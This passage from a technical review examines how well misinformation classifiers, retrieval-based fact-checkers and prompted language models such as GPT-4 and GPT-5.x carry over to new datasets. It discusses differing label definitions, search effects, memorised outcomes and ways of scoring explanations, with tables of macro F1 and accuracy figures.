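The programs discussed so far judge a text without looking anything up. Recent results show that systems that search for evidence can also fail on new material, but in a different way, even though they should depend less on the wording of their training data. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine models on four datasets. AVeriTeC has claims from fact-checking websites, SciFact has expert-written biomedical claims, ClimateCheck has social media posts about the climate, and Climate-Fever pairs climate claims with Wikipedia passages.

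Two of the nine, SANCTUARY and AIC CTU, took the top two places in a 2025 competition based on AVeriTeC. The researchers transferred only these two from one dataset to the others as complete fact-checking systems. The table compares their macro F1 scores with those of random guessing and a word-counting program that the researchers trained separately on each dataset.

| System | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-Fever |
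|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Word counting, no evidence | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| SANCTUARY | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SciFact and ClimateCheck have three labels and the other two datasets have four, so scores are directly comparable only between datasets with the same number of labels. SANCTUARY's score falls from 70.0 on SciFact to 31.5 on ClimateCheck, which is no better than guessing. However, the F1 scores that Usmanova and colleagues list for its three classes on ClimateCheck average 51, so either the 31.5 or the class scores must be wrong. Even at 51, SANCTUARY would score well below the word-counting program.

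That program has an advantage because it was trained on ClimateCheck. It uses no evidence, so its high score suggests that many of the labels can be predicted from the wording of the posts alone. SANCTUARY had no chance to learn those patterns, which partly explains its lower score.

Finding evidence was also much harder on ClimateCheck. Systems had to search 394,269 scientific abstracts, compared with 5,183 for SciFact, and informal posts share few words with abstracts. The researchers measured the effect of retrieved documents by giving the language model Llama 3.1 70B the same claims with and without them. The documents raised its accuracy by 6.8 points on AVeriTeC but lowered it by 19.4 points on ClimateCheck.

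A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, had the same difficulty. On 63 AVeriTeC claims, it was right 81.0% of the time without evidence, 38.1% with documents found by matching words, and 87.3% with evidence chosen by human annotators. The sample is small, but the 49-point gap between the two kinds of evidence is far too large to be due to chance. To work on a new subject, such systems need a search method that suits it as well as a model that can interpret the results.

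### How much label definitions explain

Even a good classifier can score low on another dataset if the two datasets define misinformation differently. A classifier that applies the first definition perfectly will make "errors" under the second. Verhoeven and colleagues found that researchers agree on the basic properties of misinformation but not on which forms to include. For example, some datasets include satire and propaganda, and others exclude them.

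The COVID-19 datasets differ most in what they contrast with misinformation. The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset contrasts false claims with true or unverified ones. The garlic study contrasts tweets that recommend garlic against the virus with any that don't, including jokes and a menu. A classifier trained on true and false claims isn't trained to handle text that makes no claim. For the tweets that Alam and colleagues collected, annotators chose one of five answers to rate how far each tweet appeared to contain false information, and researchers later reduced the five answers to two.

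The result of the test on old YouTube comments also depends on whether a false claim must be about COVID-19 to count. Before the remedy, one of the top-scoring comments from the pandemic period said that Joe Biden and Barack Obama had directly funded missiles fired at American soldiers. Yoo and KhudaBukhsh count such a flag as a mistake because the comment isn't about COVID-19, but under the rules of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, a made-up claim is "false" whatever its subject. Some of the flagged 18.3% could therefore be false statements about other subjects, though nobody has checked how many.

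Comparing tests that kept the same labelling rules with tests that did not gives an estimate of the effect of definitions. The table shows the share of each classifier's lead over random guessing that remained on the new material. The figures are calculated from macro F1 for Jiang and colleagues and the audit, but from the Matthews coefficient for misinfo-general, so small differences mean little.

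| Test | Labelling rules | Lead that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, new claims | Same | 63% |
| misinfo-general, COVID-19 articles | Same | All |
| misinfo-general, new topics | Same | 83% |
| misinfo-general, right-leaning publishers | Same | 34% |
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset to tweets about fake cures and 5G | Different | 44% |
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset to CoAID | Similar | 6% |
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset to CMU-MisCOV19 | Different | 7% |
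| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset to tweets from Alam and colleagues | Different | 1% |

Classifiers lost part of their lead in most tests that kept the labelling rules the same, so differences in definitions can't fully explain the losses. Definitions may still contribute, because the losses were generally larger when the dataset changed. But the subject, the source and the share of misinformation changed too, and these could also explain the larger losses.

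CoAID is the most informative case because its labels, like those of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, divide statements about the pandemic into true and false. Even so, the classifier lost almost all of its advantage over guessing. Warman and Kabir's test in the opposite direction, training on CoAID and testing on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, also gave results close to guessing. The datasets differ much more in where their true items come from than in what "true" means, and a classifier that had learned to recognise those sources would fail this way.

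The results of Bang and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their classifier labelled 80% of the real tweets as fake. Different definitions could explain that only if four out of five tweets that one group of annotators accepted as real were fake under the competition's rules, which is very unlikely.

Definitions and labelling errors probably matter more when scores are close. Usmanova and colleagues had two language models review 40 of the errors in their tests. Both models judged 38% of these to be mistakes in the dataset's labels or cases where either label was defensible. With so few examples, the true share could be from about a quarter to a half. The researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences of less than about five points.

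It would take little work to test directly whether differing definitions explain the classifier's low score. Annotators could relabel 300 items from CMU-MisCOV19 by the rules of the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, adding a label for items that make no claim, and then score the existing classifier again. A sharp rise in its score would mean the old labels were the main problem, while a score still near the level of guessing would mean the classifier had learned little about misinformation that applies outside its own dataset.

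## How language models score without training on the dataset

A general language model can judge claims without training on the dataset that contains them. In a 2026 test on vaccine messages from the pandemic, GPT-5.1 did about as well as the best classifier trained on those messages. On the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, an older model, GPT-4, had a macro F1 of 65.8 out of 100 without web search and 62.8 with it. Both scores are far below the 86 that Cheng and colleagues reported for their classifier, but the tests differed too much for a direct comparison.

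### Asking for a verdict

A researcher gives the model a prompt containing the claim and an instruction, such as to answer "true" or "false", then reads the verdict from the text the model generates. Some prompts also ask for an explanation. Another method is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to "True" and "False" as the next word.

In the version with web search, Thibault and colleagues used GPT-4 to analyse the claim and write search queries. A cheaper model, Command R, then retrieved web pages, usually more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per claim, and condensed them into a summary of about 200 tokens. GPT-4 could then search again or give its verdict. It received only the summaries, so it could not check them against the original pages.

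A classifier learns a dataset's shortcuts, such as the word "clinic" in MM-COVID, from labelled training examples. A language model prompted with one unlabelled claim at a time cannot discover these patterns, because prompting does not change its weights. On Twitter16, a random forest scored 95.9 using only the date, while GPT-4 without search scored 55.8.

### Tests of recent models on health claims

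For *WhatsApp Vaccine Discourse (WhaVax)*, dos Santos, Reis and colleagues (2026) had four medical professionals label 950 vaccine messages from public WhatsApp groups in Brazil as misinformation or not. GPT-5.1 had a macro F1 of 78.6 and GPT-5.2 had 78.0, compared with 79.1 for the best trained classifier. The GPT models saw eight labelled messages in each prompt, whereas the classifier was trained on about 760.

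GPT-5.1 and the trained classifier have similar average scores but make different errors. GPT-5.1 found 93.5% of the misinformation, but only 60.7% of its flags were correct. The trained classifier found 70.7%, and 71.1% of its flags were correct. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged about 173 messages. Some of these may be among the 84 messages on which the annotators split two against two, which the researchers counted as "not misinformation".

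A model can also rely on cues from its original training. One message, written in capital letters, blamed a politician's refusal to buy vaccines for hundreds of thousands of deaths. The annotators did not consider it misinformation, but 18 of the 20 models in the study did, including at least four of the six that were only prompted. Dos Santos and colleagues suggest that the models associate inflammatory language with falsehood.

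Scores are lower on HealthFC, a collection of 750 health claims labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models on it in *OpenFC*. The published percentages imply that 423 claims are labelled "not enough information", and the figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from that count.

| Model | Web search | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
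|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 61.5% | 55.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 55.9% | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 44.5% | 46.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 29.5% | 30.2 |
| Always "not enough information" | – | 56.4%* | 24.0* |

A model that never answered "not enough information" could classify at most 43.6% of these claims correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6's low accuracy may therefore partly reflect how rarely it gave that answer, and not only its medical knowledge. A three-class test on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset would have the same problem with the "unverified" label.

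Search did not help GPT-5.4 on HealthFC, but it raised the model's accuracy on AVeriTeC from 53.4% to 77.0%. AVeriTeC's claims come from fact-checking websites, so the search may simply have found the published verdicts.

Wang, Ma and Ni (2026), in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search*, used only the supported and refuted claims from HealthFC. GPT-5.2 was right on 60.9% of them without search and on 74.0% as part of a system that used Google. This looks like a clear gain from search, but the published precision and recall show that the two systems did not answer the same number of claims:

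| GPT-5.2 | Right | Wrong | Neither verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without search | 199 | 45 | 83 |
| With Google search | 242 | 85 | 0 |

Without search, GPT-5.2 was right on 82% of the claims for which it gave a verdict. With search, it gave a verdict on every claim and was right on 74%. The claims it left unanswered without search were probably harder, so search may still have helped, but much of the gain in correct verdicts comes from answering more often.

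Models do better on questions with settled answers. In *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, Siebielec and Raciborski (2026) gave four chatbots 90 multiple-choice questions from a government website. ChatGPT answered 86% correctly and Gemini 98%. Rumours are harder because they are often vague and sometimes nobody has checked them.

### GPT-4 on the COVID-19 datasets

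In 2025, Thibault and colleagues published GPT-4's scores on seven COVID-19 datasets. The 2026 tests used newer models, so the GPT-4 scores show what an earlier model could do.

| Dataset | Macro F1 without search | Macro F1 with search | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 Rumor Dataset | 65.8 | 62.8 | 50.7 |
| CoAID | 60.3 | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| MM-COVID | 86.5 | 85.6 | 51.2 |
| FibVID | 67.3 | 67.6 | 49.6 |
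| FakeCovid | 51.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 |
| Check-COVID | 85.4 | 78.8 | 47.3 |
| COVID-Fact | 67.4 | 67.5 | 52.3 |

GPT-4 did better than guessing on all seven datasets, though only barely on FakeCovid. Its score there is hard to interpret because fewer than 1% of the claims are true. A program that correctly labelled all the true claims and 95% of the false ones would have a macro F1 of only about 62, since its mistakes would far outnumber the true claims.

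Search raised the score on three datasets, by at most 1.7 points, and lowered it on the other four. A likely reason is that GPT-4 already had enough information to judge many of the claims. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) reports that models can judge many claims from memory, and that how researchers present additional information affects the results.

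Search can improve a model's accuracy considerably when the sources suit the claims. In *Use of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model for COVID-19 Fact-Checking* (2025), Li, Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4 access to the abstracts of about 127,000 papers on COVID-19. Its accuracy on 500 claims from social media and news outlets, half of them true, rose from 85.6% to as much as 97.3%. Many of these claims were medical, such as "Chewing raw onions can prevent COVID-19", and scientific papers are a good source for checking them. Papers would be much less useful for checking a rumour about a lockdown.

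### Why 66 and 86 are not comparable

Cheng and colleagues' classifier chose among true, false and unverified. Thibault and colleagues group unproven claims under "unknown", but the prompt they published for a similar test allows only "true" or "false" as answers. The GPT-4 score therefore probably covers only claims labelled true or false, which makes the task easier than the three-way classification.

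The test items differ too, because Thibault and colleagues used the later, larger copy of the dataset and the original test may have included synthetic claims.

The classifier also had thousands of labelled examples from the same dataset. From these it could learn that false claims are the most common, how news claims differ from tweets, and what the labellers found implausible. GPT-4 had none of this information, so its score better indicates how it would do on a new collection.

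Yoo and KhudaBukhsh's BERT classifier, which was trained on the dataset, is a closer comparison because they also left out the unverified claims. Its error rates on the dataset correspond to a macro F1 of about 84, about 18 points higher than GPT-4's. This advantage did not carry over to CoAID. With the classifier's error rates there and the class proportions in Thibault and colleagues' copy, its macro F1 would be about 39, compared with GPT-4's 60.

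### Valid answers marked wrong

A model's answer can contradict the label and still be reasonable. FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, labels "Dakota Fanning is not a model" as false, but the search-based system answered "true". Thibault and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different interpretations of "model", since Fanning is primarily an actress but has appeared in magazine photoshoots. For the claim "Vietnam is a place", the system answered roughly that Vietnam is not just a place but a country.

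To find out how common such cases are, two of the researchers read explanations for answers that did not match the labels. They judged each explanation to be wrong, not wrong or open to interpretation. GPT-4 with search produced the answers for LIAR-New and MM-COVID, and the older GPT-3.5 with search produced those for FEVER.

| Dataset | Errors checked | Agreed valid | Agreed invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
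| LIAR-New | 100 | 55 | 30 |
| FEVER | 100 | 38 | 34 |
| MM-COVID | 70 | 39 | 3 |

For LIAR-New, the annotators initially agreed on only 60 of the 100 cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.36, and settled the rest by discussion. They did not settle their disagreements this way for the other two datasets. On MM-COVID, only one annotator accepted a further 25 explanations, so the share of valid answers could be anywhere from 56% to 91%. The judgements depend heavily on how generously a reader interprets a claim, and both annotators knew that the answers contradicted the labels.

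Answers that matched the label rarely had invalid explanations. The annotators agreed on one such case among 100 matching answers on LIAR-New and found none on MM-COVID. A score based on labels alone is therefore more likely to understate the quality of a model's answers than to overstate it.

Suppose a model's verdict matches the label for 70 of 100 claims. If 38% of the other 30 answers are valid, as on FEVER, the model gave about 81 acceptable answers. At MM-COVID's rate of 56%, it gave about 87. A difference of a few points between two models could come entirely from how they interpret ambiguous claims. Thibault and colleagues conclude that scoring against labels alone is not a fair way to compare models that write explanations with classifiers that only choose a label.

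This check was not repeated on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, so nobody knows how far the score of 65.8 understates GPT-4's performance there. MM-COVID covers the same subject, but many of its disputed cases come from the wording of its headlines and claims, so its results may not carry over. Reading 100 of GPT-4's apparent errors on the rumour dataset would give a direct estimate.

A valid explanation is a lower standard than a correct decision. If a platform removes posts that a model labels "false", a reasonable explanation for the label does not help someone whose accurate post is removed.

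### Remembered outcomes and later evidence

The COVID-19 Rumor Dataset and many of the fact-checks behind its labels are public, so GPT-4's training text may have included the claims, the fact-checks or the labels. A model that had memorised the labels would score far above 65.8, so GPT-4 more likely benefited from articles about the events. Thibault and colleagues warn of this problem but do not measure its effect.

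Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, asked the language model Qwen3-14B to judge 2,554 claims from AVeriTeC without evidence, first as written and then with the names of people, places and other details replaced by placeholders. The share of true claims that it accepted fell from 42% to 13%. Accuracy fell only from 71% to 68%, because the model also rejected more of the false claims, which made up two-thirds of the set.

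Replacing names to stop a model from recalling the outcome of a claim can also change the claim's meaning. The model gave "Russia has developed a new vaccine to fight COVID-19" a probability of 1.00 of being true, which fell to 0.00 after the replacement. The software had wrongly tagged "COVID-19" as a person's name, so the new sentence described a vaccine to fight a person, and "false" was a sensible answer.

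To separate the two effects, Lu and Setiawan repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ended in 2017. Hiding the names made it label more true claims as true. This is weak evidence because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a program that always answered "false". The result for Qwen3-14B is more convincing. Its probability of "true" fell by 0.28 for true claims but only 0.09 for false ones. Names can also help a model judge plausibility when its training text doesn't include the outcome, so memory probably explains only part of the difference.

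If a model's training data included the outcome of a 2020 rumour, that is useful to someone who asks about the rumour today. But it makes the model's score misleading when researchers use it to predict accuracy on rumours about the next outbreak, whose outcomes will not be in the training data.

Web search adds evidence that did not exist when a claim first circulated. Until late May 2021, for example, Facebook removed posts claiming that the coronavirus was man-made. A search today returns material published after that policy changed. Li and colleagues' system also had access to later evidence. Without retrieval, GPT-4 rejected the statement that hydroxychloroquine was not safe or effective against COVID-19. One of the versions with retrieval correctly accepted it, citing a 2021 review that was unavailable in early 2020.

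Lu and Setiawan also measured this effect. They gave Qwen3-14B either all the evidence supplied with AVeriTeC or only the evidence that they could date to before the claim:

| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% |

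Evidence published after the claims accounts for at most the 3.1-point gain in the second row. The larger gain in the first row comes from comparing some evidence with none, and some of the missing evidence may have predated the claims but lacked a date. On QuanTemp++, a dataset of claims about numbers, the choice of evidence made almost no difference because little of it was published after the claims.

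Later evidence could also lower a model's score on the COVID-19 datasets. If the evidence overturns a label, as in the case of Lysol, the model's up-to-date answer counts as an error. Outdated labels or poor search results might explain why search reduced GPT-4's score on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset.

*OpenFC* describes a stricter set-up for some of its systems, in which the search tool discards undated pages and pages published after the claim, and blocks fact-checking sites. The same restrictions would work for the tweets in the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset, because Cheng and colleagues recorded when each tweet was posted. The restrictions would not remove what the model had already learned in training.

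### Scoring the explanation

If scoring against labels marks too many valid answers as wrong, researchers can score the model's explanation instead. Thibault and colleagues gave GPT-4 a claim, a professional fact-check and a model's explanation, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly the fact-check and the explanation contradicted each other. They took an average rating of 3 or less as a sign that the explanation was valid.

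These ratings agreed with the human judgements on LIAR-New 68% of the time. Thibault and colleagues compare this favourably with the 60% agreement between the two annotators, but the annotators had three options and the scorer was tested only on cases with a clear valid or invalid judgement. Of the 85 such cases among the apparent errors, 55 were valid, so accepting every explanation would have given 65% agreement. The researchers also chose the cutoff that worked best on the same data. They do not recommend the method as a main measure, and these figures support their position.

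Newer models agree with people more often, though on a narrower task. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three models' judgements of whether claims were supported with those of human annotators. On two samples of about 100 claims, agreement ranged from 80% to 95%. GPT-5.2's measured reliability depended on which annotator it was compared with. It agreed with one 94% of the time and with the other 82%, partly because it applied a stricter standard to overstated claims.

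Other methods score the evidence that a system retrieves. *Ev2R* (2024) compares it with reference evidence, and the resulting scores correlate with human ratings of entries in the AVeriTeC competition.

Wang, Ma and Ni check whether the evidence in a model's report is real. Their program counts a citation as invented if the paper was not among the search results or if the quoted sentence does not closely match the abstract. This check is easy to repeat and needs no second language model, but it cannot detect when a genuine quotation is misinterpreted. For a separate score, they use a language model to estimate how strongly each abstract supports or refutes the claim.

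Using any of these methods on the COVID-19 Rumor Dataset would take extra work, because the fields that Cheng and colleagues list do not include the fact-check behind each label. Researchers could search for the fact-checks, but there may be none for claims that the labellers judged by common sense. Someone would first have to write a reference explanation for those claims.
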